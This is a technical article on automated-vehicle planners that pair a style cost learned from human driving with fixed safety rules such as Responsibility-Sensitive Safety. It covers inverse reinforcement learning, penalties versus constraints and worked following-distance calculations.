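# Learned driving style under fixed safety rules in automated vehicle planners

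## The two layers and the reasons for separating them

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Its software usually has three stages: sensing, planning and acting. Sensing builds a description of the road and everyone on it. The planner, which is the software for the second stage, sets the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Acting turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

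Some planners learn driving style from recordings of human driving, because people brake and merge in ways that passengers find natural and that engineers struggle to write down. A planner that copies human timing can also copy human faults such as tailgating, which are then inherited habits. One remedy is to build the planner in two layers. A learned layer proposes what to do, and a rule layer blocks or replaces any proposal that breaks its written safety constraints, which training does not change. It is not obvious that this works, since the people who write the rules may make the same mistakes.

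### What a planner computes

A trajectory is a path with times attached. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) represents it as ten positions spaced 0.1 seconds apart. Planners usually look further ahead than they commit to driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes a planner that makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds, although each trajectory it considers may last ten seconds. Some planners generate a batch of candidate trajectories, score each one and choose the best. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner, as working this way.

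The score is a cost, a number that is low for good trajectories. A simple speed cost takes the difference between desired and actual speed at each step, squares it and adds up the results. If the desired speed is 15 m/s and a ten-point trajectory holds 14 m/s, each of its nine steps adds 1 and the cost is 9. At 12 m/s the cost is 81. Machine learning researchers more often use reward, which is cost with the sign reversed (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*). A style cost is learned from demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving, and is low for trajectories that resemble what the drivers did.

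Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) behind another car at the same speed. The human drivers who supplied the demonstrations tend to follow at 15 m, which is one second of travel, so the style cost is lowest near that gap. If the car in front brakes to a stop and the follower brakes equally hard after a one-second delay, the follower covers 15 m during the delay and uses up the whole gap. A half-second delay would leave 7.5 m, while a delay of a second and a half would cause a collision. Very few of the recordings will contain a collision, so nothing in them indicates that a 15 m gap is a fault. The 2017 Mobileye paper gives a two-second gap, which would be 30 m here, as an example of a following goal.

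### Constraints and penalties

An engineer who wants the car to keep more distance from the vehicle ahead can encode this in the planner as a penalty or as a hard constraint. A penalty adds a term to the cost function, while a hard constraint excludes trajectories regardless of their cost. The remaining trajectories make up the safety envelope.

Other considerations can outweigh a penalty but not a constraint. Suppose the style cost of a gap of *d* metres is (*d* − 15)², and the engineer adds a penalty of 20 for every metre by which the gap shrinks. The total cost is lowest at a gap of 25 m. If a colleague later doubles the weight on the style cost because passengers have complained of a jerky ride, the lowest-cost gap falls to 20 m, even though nobody has changed the safety term. Under an illustrative constraint of *d* ≥ 25, the planner chooses 25 m both before and after the change.

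A correct penalty exists in this example, but not in every problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show this in *Position* with a problem small enough to check by hand. The task is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, subject to sin *x* ≤ 0.5 (they allow any limit between 0 and 1). The answer is *x* = π/6. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, and no value of *c* gives π/6. For every *c* below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and the limit is broken. For every *c* above 1 it is at 0, which meets the limit by more than necessary and makes cos *x* larger than it needs to be. The penalty fails because of the functions' curvature. When both are convex (bowl-shaped), a suitable coefficient exists, though finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues also make a point about accountability that matters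 for driving. Lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning, whereas changing "25 m" to "20 m" visibly relaxes a stated requirement. However, they think a penalty may be more suitable for a soft preference, which describes most of driving style.

Published driving systems have used collision penalties that were plainly too small. Knox and colleagues examined nine reward functions from the research literature and found that seven gave a higher score to a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking place. They also calculated how often a car could crash before each function scored staying parked above driving. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as a rough estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where that standard hardly applies. Three years later, *A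 Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still described collision penalties that designers set by hand, and found no standard that defines safety in a form a reward designer could use.

A planner with constraints also needs rules for what to do after a breach, because it can't always comply again at once. When another car cuts in 10 m ahead, for example, no trajectory immediately restores a 25 m gap. Constraints applied only during training may also leave some violations. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a network for simulated racing by alternating imitation with steps that pulled its actions toward the safe set. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 15% to 1%, about a sixth of the share with the best-weighted penalty, but the trained network drove without a rule layer to prevent the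 remaining violations.

### The 2016 split

The division of labour in the two-layer planner comes from the 2016 paper. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts itself to raise its expected total. They split the driving policy (the function from situation to action) into two functions applied in turn:

trajectory = T(D(situation))

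The function D is learned and is responsible for comfort and strategy. It outputs a set of "Desires": a target speed, a lateral position on the road, and a label for each nearby vehicle, which is "give way", "take way" or "offset" (keep a distance). The function T is responsible for safety and is an ordinary optimiser, with no training. It turns the Desires into a cost, then finds the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies the hard constraints.

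Their test case was the double merge, a stretch of road where vehicles arrive from both sides and some have to cross to the other side. If D labels a vehicle "give way", T adds a cost for arriving at the crossing point less than half a second after that vehicle. For example, the cost of arriving 0.2 seconds after it is 0.3. The cost for speed is the sum of squares described above. Whatever its cost, the trajectory must satisfy two constraints. It must stay on the roadway, and no point on it may come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same moment. The paper gives no numerical values for "close" or "nearly", and the second constraint can be no more reliable than the prediction.

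In this design, people wrote the cost formulas and the learned part only chose the targets. A planner with a style cost leaves more to learning, because the shape of the cost itself comes from human data. The 2016 design also used human data, since D began as an imitation of human drivers and then improved by playing against copies of itself in a simulator. The 2016 paper describes its experiment as a demonstration because it used proprietary software and data. It reports no accident rates, so the case for the split rests on the paper's argument.

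The second reason for separating the layers is comfort. Fixed rules make a planner stable and predictable, but *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) describes them as too rigid to adapt to individual driving styles. With separate layers, the learned layer can adapt to the driver while the rules are held in reserve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017, "Typically, we do not want to even need these constraints." In the car-following scene, however, the rules may be needed constantly. If the style cost favors a 15 m gap and the rules require a longer one, the rule layer has to intervene for as long as the car is following another vehicle, so rules meant for emergencies end up setting the following distance.

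### Why average reward is a poor teacher of rare accidents

The 2016 argument for keeping safety out of the learned part starts from an overtaking manoeuvre. An attempt without an accident earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how smooth and successful it was. An attempt that ends in an accident, which happens with probability *p*, earns −*r*.

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Accidents with probability *p* and penalty *r* lower that average by *p* × *r*. If *p* is 10⁻⁶, or one accident in a million attempts, and *r* is 1,000, accidents lower the average by only 0.001. If cutting in more sharply raised the ordinary reward by 0.01 on average, that gain would outweigh several extra accidents per million attempts, and the algorithm would learn to cut in more sharply. For accidents at this rate to affect what it learns, *r* must be much larger than 1/*p*, which here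 is a million. With *r* = 10⁷, accidents lower the average by 10, which is more than the ordinary rewards can offset.

The large penalty has a price, which is variance, the usual measure of how widely a quantity scatters around its average. The paper proves that

Var(*R*) ≥ *p r*² − (*p r* + 1 − *p*)² ≈ *p r*²

where *R* is the reward of one attempt. With the numbers above, *p r*² is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁸, and the bracket takes away only about 121. Without accidents the variance could not exceed 1. In practice the training data are long runs of attempts that score between −1 and 1, interrupted about once in a million by a score of minus ten million. To estimate the average reward to within about 1, the scale on which ordinary driving differs, the algorithm needs some 10⁸ attempts. A batch of a million attempts has a 37% chance of containing no accident at all, and then it carries no direct information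 about them. The algorithm also has to estimate how the average changes as it adjusts the policy, which is harder still.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that subtracting a reference value from each reward, the standard way to reduce variance, does not solve the problem because the reference value becomes just as hard to estimate. Their target was stricter than one in a million, and with *p* = 10⁻⁹ and *r* = 10¹⁰ the variance is about 10¹¹. They conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learning framework.

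One in a million is a realistic figure for human driving. A double-merge episode in the 2016 paper covers about 400 m of road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per 400 m. For San Francisco it cites one crash per 24,800 km, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per 400 m. Liu and Feng (2022) identify the same difficulty with a different argument in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They compare learning from all driving data with learning only from the rare critical moments. If those moments make up a fraction ρ of the data, then under an independence assumption, learning from all the data makes the variance at least 1/ρ times larger.

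Rare harms are hard to learn from average reward, but the argument does not rule out learning them, and since 2016 computing has become cheap enough to allow far more training. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy called Gigaflow on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic, with collision penalties in the reward and no human data. Divided into 400-metre episodes, that is four billion attempts, enough to meet a one-in-a-million accident about 4,000 times. At their price of under $5 per million km, the driving cost less than $8,000. The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation.

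Penalties on the scale of 1/*p* also proved unnecessary. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) modelled its rewards on Gigaflow's, with a penalty of at most 2.5 for a collision at 15 m/s and a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. The requirement that *r* far exceed 1/*p* probably matters only where reckless driving brings more reward. A crash that ends the drive also forfeits all later rewards, and careful driving may give up little reward.

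These kilometres are simulated, though. According to the 2017 paper, a simulator that correctly predicts one policy's accident rate may fail for the next, because the new policy may confuse real drivers by doing something odd that the simulator does not model. So the variance argument still applies on real roads, where nobody can collect thousands of accidents, but it is now a weaker reason to think that learning cannot produce careful driving.

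The argument also doesn't establish which constraints are right, such as what the following distance should be. It only gives a reason to write the safety requirement by hand. The rarity of accidents also makes the written rules hard to check, because if accidents are too rare to train on, they won't quickly reveal that a distance in the rules is 5 m too short.

### Containment or relocation

The containment claim is that the rule layer stops inherited habits from causing harm. Its best support is that the safety guarantee does not depend on what the planner has learned. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's published formulas for safe distances and for the required response to a breach, comes with a proof by induction. On a single-lane road, a car that responds as required will not hit the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than the formulas assume.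 The proof holds even if the planner learned from tailgaters. An engineer can check it before the car moves and need not repeat it after retraining. By contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that statistically demonstrating a fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that a change to the planning software would start the count again. On this view, the learned planner in the scene would still select 15 m, but the rule layer keeps that choice from reaching the brakes or the throttle, and any human habits that remain within the safety limits affect only comfort.

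The relocation claim is that the layered design moves the error from the learned cost into the choice of rules and parameters. The best evidence comes from the 2017 paper, which openly states that the parameters trade soundness against usefulness. If the formulas assume that the car in front could brake infinitely hard, every car ahead counts as a stationary object and traffic cannot flow. Someone must therefore pick a milder assumption, and how people already drive is the natural guide to which assumptions let traffic flow.

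The paper contains an example of this. At 30 m/s, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, so it would have to stay 45 m back to be safe against a stopped car hidden behind the one in front. The paper rejects that requirement, remarking that highway drivers commonly keep much smaller gaps, and lets the planner assume that no stopped car is hidden there. Its principled defence is that the situation arises only if the car in front has behaved improperly. Still, ordinary human following distances influenced what the rule ignores. Liu and Feng add that the assumptions behind formal guarantees are hard to design and verify because they can differ between scenarios.

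A rule's wording can also be wrong. Sisask and colleagues penalised their simulated cars for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and some cars learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. A hard constraint with the same wording would also have allowed these detours.

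Both claims can be partly true, and the car-following scene can be used to test how far each one holds. One test is to train the style cost once on drivers who follow at 15 m and once on drivers who follow at 30 m, with the same rules over both. If the rules contain the habit, the two cars should have the same accident rate and differ only in comfort and in the number of interventions. A second test is to keep the demonstrations fixed and vary the braking value assumed in the rules. If the error has moved into the rules, the accident rate will change with that value. The containment claim is hardest to defend when an engineer, to keep traffic flowing, chooses parameters that put the edge of the envelope at 15 m. The rule layer then never intervenes and the compliance record is perfect, but the car follows as closely as the drivers it learned from.

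## Learning the style cost from human driving

The 15 m gap in the car-following scene came from a style cost that engineers fit to recordings. They choose demonstrations, generate candidate trajectories to compare with them, and reduce each candidate to a few features. They then fit a cost that assigns low values to the drivers' choices, and test it in closed loop, where each of the planner's decisions changes the situation it faces next. The main historical case is DriveIRL, a planner from the company Motional. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presents it as the first planner to drive a car through dense city traffic with a cost of this kind.

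### From recordings to features

Motional recorded skilled drivers in its own vehicle in central Las Vegas. The data comprise 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in all. The team mainly wanted good car-following, so it dropped scenarios in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. Much of the rest is slow, dense traffic, and in 29.4% of the scenarios the car never moves. In 6.2%, the time gap to the vehicle ahead is below 1.7 seconds, and these scenarios are tagged "Close". The one-second gap in the car-following scene would get this tag. The data include these short gaps even though hiring skilled drivers presumably keeps out reckless driving.

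DriveIRL uses a hand-written generator that proposes 50 to 150 candidates in a typical scene, each with a constant acceleration between −5.0 m/s² (hard braking) and 1.5 m/s². Because every candidate leads back to the centre of the lane, the planner cannot learn a driver's habit of hugging the kerb. It can still learn a driver's following distance, which depends on acceleration. Rosbach (2024), in *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving*, used a much denser set of candidates in work at Volkswagen, where fifteen minutes of driving yielded about 5,000 planning cycles with 5,000 candidates in each.

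The features in DriveIRL are time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead together with both vehicles' speeds, the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the largest lateral acceleration, and speed relative to the limit. Another feature combines the candidate plan with the car's last second of motion, so that the model can favor plans that continue that motion smoothly.

Time to collision does not measure the habit in the car-following scene. Both cars travel at the same speed, so the feature stays at its 4-second cap whether the gap is 15 m or 35 m. Distance is the only feature that differs, so if the engineers leave it out, both gaps will have the same cost.

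### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction from reinforcement learning: it starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Many rewards will do, including one that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. The maximum-entropy version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, gets round this by giving every candidate a probability:

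P(τ) = exp r(τ) / Σ exp r(τ′)

Here r(τ) is the reward of candidate τ, the negative of its style cost, and the sum runs over all the candidates τ′ in the scene. Under this model, drivers pick better candidates more often but do not always pick the best one. The name comes from the case where the reward is a weighted sum of features. In that case, the formula gives the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that reproduce the drivers' average features, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

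Fitting the cost means choosing r so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the loss

ℓ = −Σ log P(τ*)

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and τ* is the candidate that stands for what the driver did. If the reward is a weighted sum θ·f, each demonstration moves the weights θ in the direction

f(τ*) − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or the demonstrated features minus the features that the model currently expects. If the drivers brake more gently than expected, the weights shift towards gentle braking. The shifting stops when the averages agree.

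DriveIRL replaces the plain weighted sum with a neural network of about 88,700 parameters. The network processes each feature separately, lets the features influence one another, and turns each into a score between −1 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores. Rosbach began with a plain weighted sum and fitted a separate set of weights for each type of road. With these weights, the planner drove more like the human than it did with a single set that experts had tuned by hand. This is a practical reason to learn the cost. Another is that hand-tuning has to start again whenever somebody changes a feature.

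### Three gaps

Suppose a scene has three candidates, which settle at gaps of 15, 25 and 35 m, and the recorded drivers chose them in 70%, 25% and 5% of cases. If each candidate can have any reward, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares. The rewards for 15 m and 25 m then differ by ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03, and those for 25 m and 35 m by ln(0.25/0.05) = 1.61. Only the differences matter, because an amount added to every reward cancels out of the formula. If the cost of the 15 m gap is set to 0, the 25 m gap has a cost of 1.03 and the 35 m gap has a cost of 2.64.

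The average loss per demonstration is 0.75. A model that gives the three gaps equal shares has a loss of 1.10, and one that reverses the shares, with 70% for the 35 m gap, has a loss of 2.46. Training uses only this loss to compare costs, and by that standard the cost that favours the longest gap is by far the worst of the three.

This calculation uses only counts. The drivers may keep a 15 m gap because they find it comfortable, because they misjudge the distance, or because other cars cut into longer gaps. The counts and rewards would be the same in each case. The method turns frequency into value, so it cannot distinguish a preference from a bad habit. Adding features helps only if the habit depends on the situation. For instance, if drivers close up only in congestion, a cost that includes traffic speed can learn a longer gap for open roads.

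The planner also follows the habit more consistently than the drivers did. The drivers kept 15 m in 70% of cases, but a planner that always picks the lowest-cost candidate keeps 15 m every time.

DriveIRL modifies the pure loss slightly by multiplying each demonstration's term by (1 − P(τ*))², a correction called focal loss, so that choices the model already predicts well count for less. In the three-gap example, this flattens the fitted probabilities to about 55%, 35% and 10%, but their order does not change and the planner would still choose 15 m.

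### Testing what the cost has learned

Phan-Minh and colleagues retrained DriveIRL many times, each time with one part removed or altered. They ran each version in closed loop on 1,000 scenarios, with the other road users replaying their recorded movements. Higher scores are better for safety and comfort, and lower scores are better for collisions and tailgating.

| Version | Safety | Comfort | Collision | Tailgating |
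|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| No time to collision | 0.865 | 0.790 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| No gap and vehicle speeds | 0.862 | 0.817 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| No maximum jerk | 0.863 | 0.825 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| No maximum lateral acceleration | 0.917 | 0.821 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| No link to past motion | 0.901 | 0.697 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| No speed limit | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.002 | 0.028 |
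| No focal loss | 0.910 | 0.831 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Driver's exact path as target | 0.910 | 0.553 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Possibly unsafe candidates as targets | 0.873 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.049 |

With 1,000 scenarios, a collision score of 0.001 is about one crash, so the differences between 0.001 and 0.005 mean little. Removing time to collision raised the score to 0.055, which is far too large a jump to be due to chance. Removing the gap and speeds more than doubled the tailgating score but hardly changed the number of collisions.

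During training, the team normally shifts the car's starting position at random, typically by about a metre, so that the model learns to recover from small errors. In another test, they trained the planner without these shifts. It stayed just as close to the human's path on average, but its tailgating score rose from 0.015 to 0.055. How closely a planner follows a human's path is therefore a poor measure of safety, even when the human drives well.

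The tailgating score counts only distances under 1.5 m, which suits the slow traffic of the Strip. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 15 m behind another, would pass. Phan-Minh and colleagues derived the thresholds for all their scores from expert driving and adjusted them after road trials, so it is not surprising that the human drivers get a perfect 1.000 for safety. A habit common to all the demonstrators would probably not show up as a fault, because it would have helped to set the standard.

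### Cleaning the training target

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether rules can restrain a bad habit. No candidate matches a human drive exactly, so DriveIRL's training target is the nearest candidate that passes its safety filter, a short list of written checks. When the team chose targets without filtering first, the collision score rose from 0.001 to 0.036, or from roughly one crash to 36.

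The drivers had no collisions, so the planner wasn't copying crashes. Some of the unsafe targets were probably short gaps that didn't lead to a collision. Others may have been poor approximations, in which the nearest constant-acceleration candidate ran closer to the car ahead than the driver had. The published scores do not distinguish between the two. Using the driver's exact path would avoid the approximation, and Rosbach mentions it as an option, but in DriveIRL it cut the comfort score from 0.840 to 0.553. Phan-Minh and colleagues explain that real paths differ systematically from the generator's candidates and are not available to the planner on the road.

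Written rules can therefore shape the planner's training data as well as its behavior. This supports the containment claim, since a planner trained on cleaner targets should need fewer interventions later.

However, taking the nearest safe candidate has a side effect, which the three-gap example shows. Suppose the rules forbid gaps under 20 m. Every driver who chose 15 m is now counted as choosing 25 m, the nearest permitted candidate, whose share rises from 25% to 95%. Its advantage over 35 m grows from 1.61 to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the engineers had discarded the 15 m recordings instead, the advantage would have stayed at 1.61. Taking the nearest safe candidate therefore concentrates the tailgaters' choices at the edge of the safety envelope, and with a finer set of candidates they would be counted as exactly 20 m. The planner would then learn to prefer the smallest gap the rules allow.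 If 20 m is too short, both layers now contain the mistake and the rule layer will not intervene, which is a small example of the relocation claim.

### Imitation without a cost, and learning from comparisons

Behaviour cloning is a simpler method that trains a network to output the driver's action or path directly. Its well-known weakness is that small errors carry the car into situations that no demonstration covers, where the errors grow. It also produces a single output without ranking the alternatives, so if the rule layer of a two-layer planner rejects that output, the planner has no basis learned from people for choosing the most natural of the safe plans. A style cost provides that basis by ranking all the plans.

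Cloning can also produce a readable cost if a simpler model replaces the network. In *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller gave their planner three ways to approach a junction (a fast approach, an ordinary stop and an early stop), all of which satisfy RSS. They fitted a weighted sum of eight features, each scaled from 0 to 1, to recordings of ordinary drivers. Speed of progress received a weight of 6.3, the risk of an emergency −3.2, the risk of a harsh last-moment stop −1.5, and comfort only 0.5. The high weight on progress shows the drivers' hurry, but the weights are only roughly comparable, because an emergency risk that is nearly always close to zero can't influence many decisions whatever its weight.

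The same recordings of ordinary traffic include offences. Drivers took the right of way in breach of RSS in 17.1% of 11,081 crossings, and 4.8% of 19,671 vehicles exceeded the speed limit by 20%. The planner could not copy a forced crossing, since none of its three actions allows one. But forcing a crossing probably most resembles a fast approach, so the planner may still learn to prefer the quickest permitted option, much as the tailgaters' votes clustered at 20 m.

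Engineers can also ask raters to compare rides instead of recording drivers. The usual model for such pairwise preferences is the formula above with only two candidates:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If 70% of passengers prefer a ride with a 25 m gap to one with a 15 m gap, the reward for the longer gap is higher by ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, even if the same people drive at 15 m themselves. But passengers' ratings are biased too. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* lists following distance among the cues from which passengers form expectations about a vehicle, so they do notice the gap, but they can't observe the outcome of an emergency that doesn't happen. A one-second gap feels fine on any ride where the car ahead never brakes hard, and a rater who values smoothness may even give a lower rating to a car that brakes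 early to restore its distance.

### Personal styles

Work since 2025 has moved from modelling the average driver to modelling types of driver and then individuals. According to the overview in *PLAN-S* (2026), most of these systems apply style at the output stage, by selecting trajectories, reweighting rewards or conditioning the final policy. *Drive As You Like* (2025), for example, gives its planner a separate output for each driving strategy and uses a language model to choose one based on the passenger's request.

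Following distance is one of the clearest marks of driving style, which makes learning style from human drivers a problem for safety. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 30,000 real driving scenarios as aggressive, normal or conservative, using written rules and a vision-language model, with human checks of the borderline cases. A scenario is labelled aggressive if either method flags it, conservative only if both agree, and normal otherwise. The thresholds in the rules come partly from the statistics of the drivers themselves, so a short gap that most people keep may well be labelled normal. The benchmark holds collision avoidance and road-keeping constant across styles but lets following distance vary.

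Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, recorded 50 people in a simulator, each driving the same four one-kilometre routes repeatedly. They describe a driver's style by the ten quantities that differ most between drivers. On highways, time to collision is among the strongest of these. A small network learns to estimate the quantities from a trajectory, and the team then adjusts the last stage of a planner to match the chosen driver's style. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, two sets of drives by the same person score 0.94 and drives by different people score 0.68. The adjusted planner scores 0.68 against its own driver, up from 0.67, so by this measure it is about as similar to that driver as another person is. Even so, roughly three-quarters of 50 participants preferred it to the unadjusted planner. In a further comparison, behaviour cloning scored 0.681, preference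 learning 0.680, inverse reinforcement learning 0.659 and the team's own method 0.706. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has no evident advantage in reproducing a person's style, and the better reason to choose it for a layered planner is the ranking it provides.

In some systems, personal preferences can loosen the safety term itself. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a profile of the driver's habits with spoken instructions such as "I'm late for work". Its reward is the sum of safety, efficiency and comfort terms, and the safety term checks whether time to collision stays above a threshold. A language model proposes the weights and the threshold for each instruction, and experts review them. An aggressive instruction lowers the threshold. In simulation, the average distance to the car ahead was 26.4 m under aggressive instructions and 30.1 m under conservative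 ones, and the share of routes completed successfully was 67.4% and 71.6%, respectively.

In *PEDRA*, Tian and Shi describe a system that learns from fifteen minutes of driving how much space a person keeps on each side of the car, but never lets the front margin fall below the RSS distance. They trained it on a risk-tolerant, a moderate and a cautious driver and tested all three versions on 44 simulated routes where the unmodified planner had repeatedly crashed. The collision rate was 85.3% for the version trained on the risk-tolerant driver, 56.8% for the moderate driver and 53.0% for the cautious driver. All three versions had the same RSS minimum, so the difference came from the drivers' demonstrations.

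This is only weak evidence against the containment claim, because the controller did not strictly enforce the safety rules. It blends the planner's command with a safer one in proportion to the threat, and the risk-tolerant version violated RSS distances in 30% of video frames, compared with 7% for the cautious version. A filter that rejects unsafe trajectories might have narrowed the gap between the drivers. One person per profile is also very little evidence about types of driver.

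### Whether passengers want their own style

Personalisation usually assumes that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 15 students, who first drove a simulated route themselves. At a later session they rode through parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own, though they did not know it was theirs. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task, and on average they chose a significantly more defensive one.

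Between 80% and 93% of participants, depending on the task, preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The correlation between the style people preferred and the style they thought was theirs was 0.86, while the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and how they actually drove was only 0.40. Someone who keeps a 15 m gap may believe they keep 25 m and want the car to do the same, but inverse reinforcement learning from their driving will produce a 15 m gap. Basu and colleagues therefore warn against relying on demonstrations alone.

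A test of fifteen students in a simulator without motion is not conclusive, and the pattern did not hold on every task. On one task, several participants had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. Later studies mostly found similar results. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, only some subjects liked their own style best, and the majority favoured a passive style that adapts to oncoming traffic. Drivers in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* preferred the more automated of two systems, although it changed lanes quite differently from how they did.

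By contrast, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, see earlier research as converging on the view that mimicking the driver improves comfort and other aspects of the experience. They add that the benefit may depend on trust in the car and on conditions such as weather. Researchers may disagree partly because they ask participants different questions. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, had participants judge comfort and naturalness separately. A passenger could find a 15 m gap natural but still be uncomfortable with it.

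People who cannot demonstrate what they want may be able to state it. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets users express preferences as logical formulas, such as a dislike of overtaking on the right or of being sandwiched between two cars. The planner ranks only manoeuvres that already satisfy RSS, and the stated preferences help determine the order. The trial had three volunteers and five ready-made preferences, so it provides little evidence of how well people would manage with a free choice. The method does prevent one way of inheriting habits, since users will not list a following distance they have never noticed in their own driving. However, it also misses the timing and smoothness that people cannot put into words.

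## Writing the safety envelope

A safety rule has to be more precise than a style preference, which can stay vague because the learned cost fills in the details. "Keep a safe distance" becomes a constraint only when somebody turns it into a quantity that the planner can compute from current sensor measurements.

RSS does this for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. They condensed it into five common-sense rules:

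1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Cut in only where there is enough room.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Drive more carefully where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each finished rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The proper response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if it starts while the condition still holds. The condition depends only on current values, so the vehicle can check it to confirm that the response would still prevent a future collision. Each pair covers one kind of scene, such as a single lane or a crossing, and somebody has to write and prove each pair separately.

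### The following distance

The first rule is the simplest to formalise. On a single lane, the worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still speeding up. The car behind then takes a moment to respond, and brakes less hard. The smallest gap from which it still stops in time is

d = [vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)]₊

The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. The values below are illustrative, and choosing real ones is a separate problem.

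| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the car-following scene |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the car behind | 15 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the car in front | 15 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the car behind during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least braking of the car behind after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking of the car in front | 8 m/s² |

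During the half-second response, the car behind covers 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s. It then needs another 32 m to brake to a stop, for a total of 39.75 m. The car in front stops within 14.06 m. The safe distance is the difference, about 25.7 m. With a response time of one second, it grows to about 38 m. Hasuo cites example values with a response time of 0.3 s and the same other three parameters, which give a safe distance of about 21 m.

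The demonstrators' 15 m gap is outside the envelope in all three cases. In the worst case, the car behind would hit the stopped car at about 33 km/h from that gap.

This result is stricter than the earlier calculation, in which both cars braked equally hard and a half-second delay left 7.5 m to spare. The main reason is that *b* is half of *B*. Even with no response time, that difference in braking requires a gap of 14 m. If *b* were also 8 m/s², the safe distance would be 9.7 m and the 15 m gap would be inside the envelope.

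Hasuo defines *b* as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, whereas Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, define it as the least braking the car is capable of. The two values are very different for a car with good brakes on a dry road. Under Hasuo's definition, part of the 25.7 m is there to spare the passengers a hard stop.

### The proper response and the proof

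Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The proper response for the car behind is to avoid accelerating harder than *a* for the first ρ seconds, then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not move off while the gap is unsafe. The only requirement for the car in front is that it not brake harder than *B*. Hasuo points out that the response can be harsh. If the gap in the scene shrinks from 25.8 m to 25.6 m and stays there for half a second, the car behind must brake at 4 m/s² even though the car in front has done nothing.

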